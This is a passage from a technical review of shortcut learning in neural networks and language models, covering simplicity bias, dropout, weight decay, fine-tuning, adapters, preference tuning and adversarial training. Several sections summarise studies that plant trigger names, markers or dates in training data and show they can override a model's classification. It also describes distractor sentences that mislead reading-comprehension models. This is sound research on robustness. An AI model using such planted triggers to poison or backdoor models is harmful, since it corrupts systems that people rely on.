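In the more telling experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple input so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, while 49 inputs with seven bands still predicted all of them. Even with the best of 180 combinations of training settings, each network scored only about 95% on ordinary test data and fell to 50% when the simple input lost its information. The networks' accuracy on the training data was 98% or more, so they had memorised most of the examples that the simple input could not predict.

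Combining several networks did not solve the problem. In a noisier version of the data, single networks scored about 75%, and so did ensembles of three, five and ten, because every network made the same mistakes. When there were several simple inputs, adversarial training made networks combine more of them, but the networks still ignored the complex inputs.

Natural text has no such clear division between simple and complex features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that studies of this bias used partly artificial data because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature. The results prove that a network can rely on a less accurate feature over a more accurate one, but they don't show how often this happens in a language model.

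Simplicity is only one of the things that make a feature easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They generated data with an intended feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often, then varied the size of the shortcut's signal. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so the researchers measured how much more a network relied on it than the ideal classifier did.

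In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, networks relied too much on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when its signal was 64 times as large as that of the more reliable feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and nearly absent in purely linear models. In a version with pictures, each feature set the colour of a shape, and an image network relied too much on the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label better. Length and style are spread over a whole text, so they may also be easy for networks to pick up, but the experiments did not test text.

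### The cost of a large margin

Running out of gradient is not the whole explanation, because a shortcut can win even when training continues until the loss is almost zero. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, demonstrate this with a linear model and 1,000 training examples. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and 300 inputs:

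- a shortcut, equal to +10 or −10, whose sign matches the label 90% of the time
- an intended feature, equal to the label itself
- 298 random numbers that have nothing to do with the label

The model could classify everything correctly from the second input alone. It reached 100% accuracy on the training data but stayed below 40% on a test in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

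The cause is the loss function. An example's margin, $m$, is the model's score multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. When a linear model can separate the classes, long training brings it towards the weights that solve

$$\min_{w} \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every example } i$$

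These weights give every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squares. A margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 if the model uses only the intended feature, but a weight of only 0.1 if it uses the shortcut, because the shortcut's input is ten times as large. The sum of squares is then 0.01 instead of 1.

The shortcut gets about 100 of the training examples wrong, but the model can correct these with the random numbers. Each example has its own set of 298, so weights that align with the sets in the misclassified examples raise the margins on those examples and have much less effect on the others. This is memorisation, so it fails on new examples, which have different random numbers. In the test data, accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut gave the right answer and about 30% where it didn't.

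Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut outweighs the intended feature if minority examples are rare enough, the random inputs numerous enough and the shortcut's scale large enough. This result doesn't require the model to have more parameters than training examples. Hermann and colleagues' finding about linear models seems to conflict with it, probably because their data had no random inputs to memorise and neither feature was perfect. Real sentences contain many accidental details, such as rare names, that could play the same role as the random inputs.

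### Frequent cue words and early learning

In text, a cue that occurs often affects more training steps than a rare one. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* ranks the words in a dataset by a measure that rewards frequency as well as correlation, called local mutual information:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y) \cdot \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose there are three equally common labels. A word that makes up 1% of the text and appears with "contradiction" half the time scores $0.005 \times \log 1.5 \approx 0.0020$. A word that makes up 0.01% of the text and always appears with "contradiction" scores $0.0001 \times \log 3 \approx 0.0001$. The common word ranks far higher despite its weaker correlation. The top 5% of words in each ranking were mostly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation.

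The researchers then estimated how much each word contributed to the predictions of a BERT model trained on MNLI. In 25.3% of the training examples, the most important word came from the top 5%, and in 66.0%, at least one of the three most important words did. Common words make up much of any English sentence, so a randomly chosen word would often come from the top 5% too. The position of the most important word is more direct evidence of a shortcut. It was usually in the hypothesis (in 94.6% of contradictions, for example), although the task is to compare the hypothesis with the premise.

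They also divided the training data into an easy half, rich in shortcuts, and a hard half. When BERT saw the easy half first, its accuracy on held-out data rose quickly, then fell once the hard examples began. This suggests that the model learns shortcuts early. However, the argument is partly circular, because one of the two criteria for calling an example easy was that, after one pass through the data, the model already treated it much as the final model did.

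Even a rare cue can become a shortcut. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted one actor's name in positive film reviews and another's in negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify the reviews. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, inserting the name associated with the wrong label cut accuracy from 77% to 44%. At 1%, it made the model misclassify every review.

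### Where the shortcut sits in the network

Eshuijs and colleagues traced how a name in a review changed the model's prediction. They ran the same review with a planted name and with a neutral one, copied selected internal values from one run into the other, and checked which values changed the prediction. Early layers attached information to the name. A few attention heads (components that move information between word positions) near the output then passed this information on as direct support for a label. Copying only the values along this route reproduced 57% of the accuracy drop that one name caused in positive reviews.

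Switching off the identified heads reduced the average drop from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point. Nearly all the remaining drop came from one of the two names. The model had therefore also learned to use the rest of the review, but the names could override it.

Shortcuts may not always be easy to isolate. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained different parts of image networks on data with and without a shortcut. No single block of layers accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the unintended feature, and the later layers mostly by losing intended features.

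### What dropout penalises

Dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, but a model can rely on a shortcut without overfitting, because the shortcut also works on held-out data. Dropout might still change which features a model learns, but there are theoretical reasons to expect it could either increase or reduce reliance on shortcuts.

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, show that dropout weakens some kinds of feature more than others. An interaction of order $k$ is an effect that depends on $k$ inputs together and that no smaller group of them can explain. In Eisenstein's four phrases, for example, neither "isn't" nor "great" indicates the sentiment alone, but the pair does, which is an interaction of order two. If dropout removes each input with probability $p$, all $k$ inputs survive with probability

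$$r_p(k) = (1-p)^k$$

Lengerich and colleagues prove that the training signal from such an interaction shrinks by this factor, so the model learns the interaction more slowly.

| Inputs needed | Survives if dropout removes 10% | Survives if dropout removes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% |

Suppressing patterns that involve many inputs usually helps, because so many of them can arise by accident. With 25 inputs there are 300 possible pairs and 53,130 possible groups of five. When Lengerich and colleagues trained networks on pure noise, dropout suppressed these high-order patterns most. Less dropout works better when the label really does depend on several inputs. When the researchers added a rule to a collection of newsgroup posts, the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for a rule with one input to 0.125 for a rule with three.

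Dropout penalises understanding a sentence more than it penalises using a shortcut. "Never" is a cue on its own, whereas understanding "The doctor was paid by the actor" takes both nouns and the words "was", "paid" and "by". If each word has a 10% chance of being dropped, the cue survives 90% of the time, but all five words survive together only 59% of the time. Length also remains usable as a shortcut, because each word adds to the count separately. If dropout removes a tenth of the words from every article, the long ones are still longer.

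Dropout can also work against the shortcut. When it removes "never", the model has to predict from the remaining words, and its error pushes it towards the intended feature again. A pass is useful only when the cue is missing and all five other words are present, which happens with probability $p(1-p)^5$. This is 5.9% at a dropout rate of 10% and never exceeds 6.7% at any rate. Dropout thus gives the model some practice without the cue, but raising the rate soon destroys the relation faster than it removes the cue.

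Dropout usually removes hidden units, whereas both arguments assume that it removes words. When it removes hidden units, the formula counts the units that have to work together, as Lengerich and colleagues point out, and a single unit may already combine several words. This matters most for pre-trained models such as BERT, which can represent grammatical relations before fine-tuning begins. If a few units represent "the actor paid the doctor" as directly as others represent the cue "never", dropout should give the cue no advantage.

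An experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that a head start on complex inputs helps only partly. They began training with networks that already used the complex inputs, then added a simple one. The networks started to use the simple input, and those with a weaker head start stopped using the complex inputs entirely.

Dropout did not help in two direct tests on artificial data. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with dropout rates of 5% and 10% still used only the simple input. In Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment with the crescents, dropout did not restore the curved boundary. Both groups used small networks trained from scratch, so the results may not carry over to BERT.

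The evidence from text is less direct. Sagawa and colleagues' BERT model had a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy despite dropout, but they did not report the gap without dropout. Pal and Tople compared classifiers with and without dropout, but tested them with word swaps, and the results were mixed. A better test would be to fine-tune the same model several times at each of several dropout rates and compare accuracy on HANS sentence pairs for which word matching gives the wrong answer.

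### Weight decay, early stopping and other penalties

Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, is another standard remedy for overfitting. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Puli and colleagues' example suggests that it can make shortcut learning worse, because the model in that example relied on the shortcut for needing smaller weights, which weight decay favours. They report that the reliance persisted with L2 regularisation. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Pezeshki and colleagues found any benefit from it.

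Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. The held-out data normally contain the same shortcut, so this accuracy doesn't reveal whether the model relies on it. If the model learns the shortcut first, stopping early can also prevent it from learning other features. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' waterbird results, where worst-group accuracy was far lower with early stopping than after longer training. But longer training doesn't always help. Puli and colleagues' model was still worse than chance on the shifted test after 50,000 passes through the data, because it had memorised the minority examples.

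A stronger penalty can reduce reliance on a shortcut, but it may also suppress the intended features. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested several penalties on a final linear layer whose inputs came from trained networks. They divided these inputs into known intended features and a mixture of other intended features and shortcuts. Most of the penalties left the known features alone, but the penalties could not separate the shortcuts from the intended features in the mixture.

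A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the outcome equals an intended feature $U$, and that a shortcut $S$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $U$ in the training data. Both have a variance of one. With enough data and no penalty, a linear model gives $U$ a weight of 1 and $S$ a weight of 0. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, the weights solve

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_U \\ w_S \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

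which gives $w_U \approx 0.73$ and $w_S \approx 0.23$. The penalty has created reliance on the shortcut, because two moderate weights cost less than one large one. Hong and colleagues state as a general result that L2 regularisation never enlarges a shortcut's weight. This example contradicts that, and so does one of their own experiments, in which the penalty increased reliance on a shortcut that was correlated with an intended feature.

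Their test on MultiNLI used features from BERT. Every contradiction in the training data contained a negation word, but in the test data the entailments contained negation words instead. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weight on the shortcut but also made the predictions worse. On coloured images of digits, a suitable penalty reduced reliance on colour and improved the predictions. The penalties were less dependable beyond linear models. In a small neural network, they failed even on a kind of shortcut that they had removed from a linear model.

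One penalty worked in all three of the researchers' artificial tests with a linear model. It shrinks each feature's weight according to an estimate of how much that feature really affects the outcome. In those tests they supplied the estimates themselves, setting the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other feature's to 1.

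## What fine-tuning does to shortcuts

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned from billions of words, so it could affect shortcuts in three ways. It might erase shortcuts from pre-training, add new ones from the task data, or, with suitable data, remove a shortcut that the model already uses. Pal and Tople's word-swapping attack succeeded 14 to 16 points more often after they updated the word vectors, but this result is relevant only to the second possibility.

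### Full fine-tuning, the last layer and adapters

Fine-tuning's effect on shortcuts may depend on which parameters change. Full fine-tuning can alter the model's features, while training only the last layer changes how much weight each feature gets. Last-layer training therefore can't erase a feature learned in pretraining, but it can change whether the model uses it.

Between these two lies a small adapter. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

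$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. Only these two matrices change during training. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, as in the smaller BERT, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 numbers, while an adapter adjusts 1,536 at rank 1 and 98,304 at rank 64. An adapter can therefore change the features inside the network, but only in a limited number of directions.

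All three options normally minimise the same average loss, which rewards any feature that predicts the label.

### What carries over from pre-training

There is little direct evidence on whether fine-tuning erases inherited features, and the clearest comes from images. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested how accurately a simple classifier could read an unintended feature from a network's final features before and after fine-tuning. In celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, the unintended feature was the person's gender, and it became harder to read in many networks. They found no consistent change in the waterbird photographs or a set of satellite images. A feature that stays readable does no harm if the last layer ignores it, but later training can still use it.

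Pre-training also influences which feature a model uses when more than one fits the task data. Suppose all the code in the training data has Spanish text and all the prose is in English. A classifier can separate the two classes by language or by content, and only testing it on Spanish prose or English code will show which it uses. In 2026, researchers built 663 such pairs of features from a set of 37. They trained classifiers on them by fully fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and by fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the frozen model's internal values as input.

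They found that a single number for each feature, which they called its strength, predicted most of the outcomes. Let $D_{AB}$ be how strongly a classifier favours feature $A$ over feature $B$ on the mismatched passages, measured in log-odds. Then

$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two strengths. Chess ratings predict the result of a game in much the same way. For pairs left out of the calculation, the strengths predicted the winning feature 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% of the time for probes. Language was one of the strongest features and beat the difference between code and prose. Whether a passage contained lies was one of the weakest.

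The two methods ranked the features differently, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Probes mostly followed whichever feature changed the frozen model's internal values most, so they largely reflected pre-training. Fine-tuned classifiers were easier to redirect. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved them towards it but had hardly any effect on probes. Adding one of the mismatched combinations to the training data, with the intended label, redirected them on nearly every pair. In 69% of cases, the classifier also got the other mismatched combination right. An AI system ran most of these experiments and nobody reviewed its code in detail, so the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern.

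### Shortcuts that the task data add

Fine-tuning can add a shortcut that the original model did not use. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, put a fixed marker at the start of every negative film review in a training set and left the positive ones alone. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-0.5B classified about 88% of test reviews correctly, whether or not following the marker would have given the right answer. After full fine-tuning, it relied mostly on the marker. It scored about 51% on a test set in which half the reviews of each kind carried the marker, and its accuracy was 83 points higher where following the marker gave the right answer than where it gave the wrong one. Since the two groups were equal in size, their accuracies work out at about 92.5% and 9.5%.

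Adapters have the same weakness. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into the training texts of one class. In the simplest version, every text of that class contained one date at a random position. They then put a date into all 25,000 test texts. The comparison model split these texts 14,003 to 10,997 between the two classes. In models with a rank-64 adapter, the date outweighed the rest of the text. They put 98.7% of the texts in the first class when the date had appeared with that class in training, and 98.0% in the second class when it had appeared with the second.

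The effect of rank was less clear. When half the texts of one class contained a single planted token, a higher rank made a small model rely on it more. When the planted tokens amounted to 10% of a text's length, a higher rank seemed to reduce this reliance. On film reviews at rank 1, the smallest model was 20.1 points more accurate with the tokens than without them, but at rank 64 the difference was 7.0 points.

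That difference measures reliance imperfectly. A model that is right 95% of the time on clean text can gain at most five points from a planted token, however heavily it relies on the token. Higher ranks may therefore have narrowed the difference just by improving accuracy on clean text. Longer training also narrowed it, from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000, which fits this explanation. On common-sense questions, the same model's difference stayed at about 10 points at every rank. A much larger model, with 24 billion parameters, still gained 12.3 points from dates planted in film reviews.

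Comparing ranks does not show whether adapters are worse than full fine-tuning. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) examines this for attacks on the training data, and identifies the rank and the spread of the adapter's starting values as crucial. Sun and Troitskii compared the two methods on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which toxic ones more often mention groups such as women or Muslims. Low-rank adapters sometimes had a smaller gap between majority and minority examples, but their overall accuracy was also lower. As rank and accuracy rose, the gap approached or exceeded that of full fine-tuning, so on this evidence, choosing an adapter neither causes nor prevents reliance on shortcuts.

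### Learning from a few hundred exceptions

The marker in the film reviews had no exceptions, but most natural shortcuts have some. By 2020, researchers already knew that pre-trained models did better than others on some tests whose data differed from the training data. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that this improvement depended on a small number of minority examples in the fine-tuning data, in which the shortcut fails. A common explanation at the time was that pre-trained models had seen so much varied text.

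They trained models for NLI on MNLI and used HANS as the shifted test. They also trained models on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and used PAWS as the shifted test. In QQP, question pairs that share all their words are nearly always paraphrases. PAWS contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", which share their words but differ in meaning. The table gives average percentage accuracy over five training runs.

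| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT, smaller | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT, larger | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pre-training helped a lot on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. Both training sets, MNLI and QQP, contain a few exceptions to the shortcut. In 727 of MNLI's 393,000 pairs, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. QQP has 247 pairs of questions that use the same words but have different meanings.

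To test whether these exceptions mattered, Tu and colleagues ranked MNLI's neutral and contradictory pairs by word overlap and removed them, starting with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. By the time they had removed 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models did about as badly as models without pre-training. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. Pre-training had therefore made the models better at learning from a few relevant examples, but had not taught them to handle these sentences without any.

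This also explains part of the difference from Puli and colleagues' artificial model, which memorised its minority examples by their random details. A pre-trained model already represents much of English grammar, so it can learn something from the exceptions in MNLI that also works on new sentences. But it learns from them slowly. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off will miss that improvement.

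Some exceptions are harder to learn from than others. Tu and colleagues trained models directly on 11,990 examples from each shifted test. All the models soon reached 100% on HANS, which uses a handful of sentence templates, but they had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more varied. So a few hundred exceptions may be enough for one shortcut but far too few for another.

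Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Removing 228 exceptions from QQP eliminated most of this gain, lowering accuracy to 38.2%. Removing 228 random QQP examples instead lowered it only to 44.3%.

### Retraining the last layer

If exceptions are so useful, a developer can collect more of them and train on those. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that it can be enough to retrain the last layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

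1. Fine-tune the whole network in the ordinary way, shortcuts included.
2. Take a small held-out set and balance it, so that each combination of label and unintended feature appears equally often.
3. Discard the last layer and train a new one on the balanced set, with the rest of the network frozen.

In MNLI's held-out data, the smallest group is the 613 entailments with a negation word. With six groups, a balanced set therefore has at most 3,678 pairs, compared with about 206,000 in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues drew ten such sets at random, trained a last layer on each and averaged the weights. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%, while its average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.1%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, and average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

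The method works only if the frozen layers still represent the intended feature. In the waterbird experiments, the networks had learned what the birds looked like, but the backgrounds could override this. An ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original photographs and 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water reached 94% on the grey pictures.

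A feature can be present in a network even when it has no influence on the predictions, which qualifies Shah and colleagues' finding that networks can ignore complex features completely. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated a related experiment using pictures with a simple digit above a harder image. When the digit always matched the label, the networks' predictions depended on the digit alone. In two of the three versions, a new last layer could still recover the harder feature well. In the third, which paired digits with photographs of cars and trucks, it could do so only when the training data included some pictures whose digit didn't match the label.

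Izmailov and colleagues then asked whether training methods designed to reduce shortcut learning produce better features. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group, and retrained the last layer in both cases.

| Worst-group accuracy of BERT | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Ordinary training, new last layer | 72.6% | 78.8% |
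| Group DRO | 73.5% | 80.4% |
| Group DRO, new last layer | 73.3% | 77.3% |

(The CivilComments figures differ from Kirichenko and colleagues' partly because this comparison used broader groups.) Group DRO was far ahead at first, but retraining the last layer removed most or all of its advantage, which had come mainly from weighting the features better. Pre-training had a much larger effect on the features themselves. An image network never fine-tuned on the waterbird photographs reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy with only a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning.

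With the new last layer, worst-group accuracy on MNLI still stayed well below the average, possibly because useful information disappears before it reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, trained the new classifier on selected features from every layer and report significant improvements on several standard benchmarks. This fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that later layers of image networks tend to lose intended features.

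Last-layer retraining also requires someone to know the shortcut and label the held-out examples for it. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) describes a way to find useful examples without that knowledge. An example is usually called forgettable if a model classifies it correctly at one point in training and wrongly later, or never gets it right. If a model learns a shortcut early, the exceptions to that shortcut will tend to be forgettable. The method fine-tunes BERT or XLNet, a similar model, for three passes over the full training set, then for three more over only the forgettable examples, with a smaller learning rate. Wrongly labelled examples are also hard to learn, so the second stage may train the model on mistakes.

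### Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning

These experiments all used classifiers. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three ways of fine-tuning models that write their answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each word in a good answer and never uses the bad ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. Its loss is

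$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model now gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability before training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. It makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely than they were under the original model.

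DPO would seem especially prone to shortcuts, because if every preferred answer contains a date and no rejected answer does, the model can lower its loss just by favouring dates. Shuieh and colleagues planted such patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy at 10%, then at 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
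|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: good answers contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: good answers contain certain words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: answer is never early in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
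| Documents: good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: tiny permitted vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

DPO and KTO were more accurate on maths, and SFT was more accurate on most of the document questions. On two further instruction tasks, nearly every model failed at both levels. The change in accuracy between the 10% and 90% levels is a better guide to a method's resistance to shortcuts than its overall accuracy. By that measure, DPO was the steadiest on document questions, while SFT had the two largest falls.

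The preference methods may have held steady because they changed the models less than SFT did. SFT made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003 and KTO one at 0.000005. No model was trained on data without planted patterns, so the table can't show how much damage the 10% versions had already done.

The planted words and dates barely affected accuracy with any method. That doesn't prove the models ignored them, because an answer with an unnecessary date can still be correct. Accuracy fell most when the preferred answer in the training data was nearly always "no answer". A model that imitates such data will stop answering, which is a different problem from relying on a word or a date.

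### Removing part of the update afterwards

Sun and Troitskii tried to remove shortcuts after fine-tuning, without further training. They subtracted each original weight matrix from the fine-tuned one and split the difference into simple components, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

In this singular value decomposition, $\sigma_i$ gives the size of each component, and the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ give its direction. The researchers added only the largest components, between 5% and 20% of them in the best cases, back to the original weights.

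The experiments covered three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI, QQP and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The accuracy gap between majority and minority examples shrank by 23% to 68% in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The abstract describes the largest reduction as fivefold, but a cut of 68% is about threefold. Keeping the smallest components or a random selection worked less well.

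Sun and Troitskii suggest that fine-tuning puts the main task into the large components of the update and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, into the small ones. A simpler possibility is that discarding most of the update partly returns the model to its original state, in which it relied less on the shortcut. This happened with the film-review marker, where keeping 5% of the components raised accuracy from 51% to 87%, about its level before fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that both effects may contribute on the other datasets.

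They describe the method as needing no group labels. The truncation needs none, but they picked the best share of components for each model and dataset by measuring the gap on group-balanced validation data, which requires labels. They also report their results on that same data, so the reductions look somewhat larger than a user should expect.

### Data and procedure

The evidence so far suggests that the choice of data matters more than fine-tuning itself. Tu and colleagues kept the model, the procedure and the number of examples the same, and accuracy on HANS still depended on which examples they removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer on held-out examples gave significantly better results than retraining it on examples the network had already seen. A likely reason is that the network had memorised the minority examples in its training data, which left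 the new layer little to correct.

The fine-tuning procedure also affects reliance on shortcuts. Longer fine-tuning helped BERT on HANS, and truncating the update reduced gaps without any new data. But longer fine-tuning helped because the data contained exceptions to the shortcut, and truncation can only remove part of what fine-tuning added. If a fake-news classifier relies on length, full fine-tuning on more articles with the same link between length and label does not discourage it from relying on length. Short real articles and long fake ones discourage that reliance if there are enough of them for the model to learn what else separates real news from fake.

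## What adversarial training does to shortcuts

Pal and Tople argued, but did not test, that adversarial training reduces a model's reliance only on the words in the altered examples. Whether they were right depends on what "adversarial training" means. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) lists five kinds for text, including adding altered examples to the training data, perturbing the input slightly during training, and involving people in the process. Researchers also use the term for a method that leaves the text unchanged and trains a second network to find unwanted information inside the first.

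| Procedure | What changes | Shortcuts it could remove | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding altered texts | The training data | Those that the alterations break | A way to alter texts without changing the label |
| Perturbing word vectors | The numbers that represent each word | Those that a small shift can reverse | Only the ordinary training data |
| Collecting examples that fool a model | The training data | Those that the writers discover | People to write and check examples |
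| Training a second network | The model's internal representation | Those that the second network can detect | A named feature, or a part of the input that should not reveal the label |

### Adding altered texts

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a phrase in a passage. A model can often find the answer by looking for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. To make this shortcut fail, they added a sentence that resembles the question but is about something else. For a question about which city Tesla moved to in 1880, they added that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881, which leaves the correct answer, Prague, unchanged.

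Their main method, AddSent, replaces some of the question's words with antonyms or with similar names and numbers. It then picks a fake answer from a fixed list, combines it with the altered question to form a statement, and adds that to the end of the passage. Paid workers correct the grammar, and AddSent keeps the version that misleads the model most. Sixteen models' average F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. One of the main models took 96.6% of its wrong answers from the added sentence. When the added sentence was chosen at random from the versions, instead of being the most misleading one, people's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

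Jia and Liang then retrained one model, BiDAF, on the original data plus a version of each example with an added sentence. They tested it on AddSent and on a variant, AddSentMod, which uses different fake answers and puts the added sentence at the start of the passage.

| Test | Original training | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
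| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining raised the score by 35.6 points on AddSent but by only 4.9 on AddSentMod. The model had apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. AddSentMod changes both the position of the added sentence and the fake answers, so the experiment doesn't show which cue mattered more.

This partly supports Pal and Tople's argument, although the model learned something about the added sentence's position as well as its words. The added sentences were exceptions to the word-matching shortcut, like the minority examples that helped BERT on HANS, but they were so alike that the model could recognise them without reading the passage properly. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) identifies the same two cues and proposes more varied sentences, placed at random positions. Variety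 should help because it leaves fewer cues that identify an added sentence, but it can't help with a shortcut that none of the alterations break. For example, if the alterations only swap words, the model can still rely on length.

Many later methods generate the alterations by attacking the model as it trains. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared three such methods, all of which replace words, with several alternatives. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews from IMDB or a smaller collection called MR. They measured how often four word-swapping attacks succeeded and how accurately the models classified reviews of businesses on Yelp.

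| Training method | Average attack success, IMDB | Yelp accuracy after IMDB | Yelp accuracy after MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 91.2% | 87.1% |
| Word replacement (three methods) | 49.2–59.5% | 89.2–90.0% | 80.4–83.6% |
| Translation into another language and back | 41.6% | 91.5% | 87.8% |
| Vector perturbation, raising the loss | 66.2% | 92.1% | 88.2% |
| Vector perturbation, changing the prediction | 71.4% | 92.1% | 81.8% |

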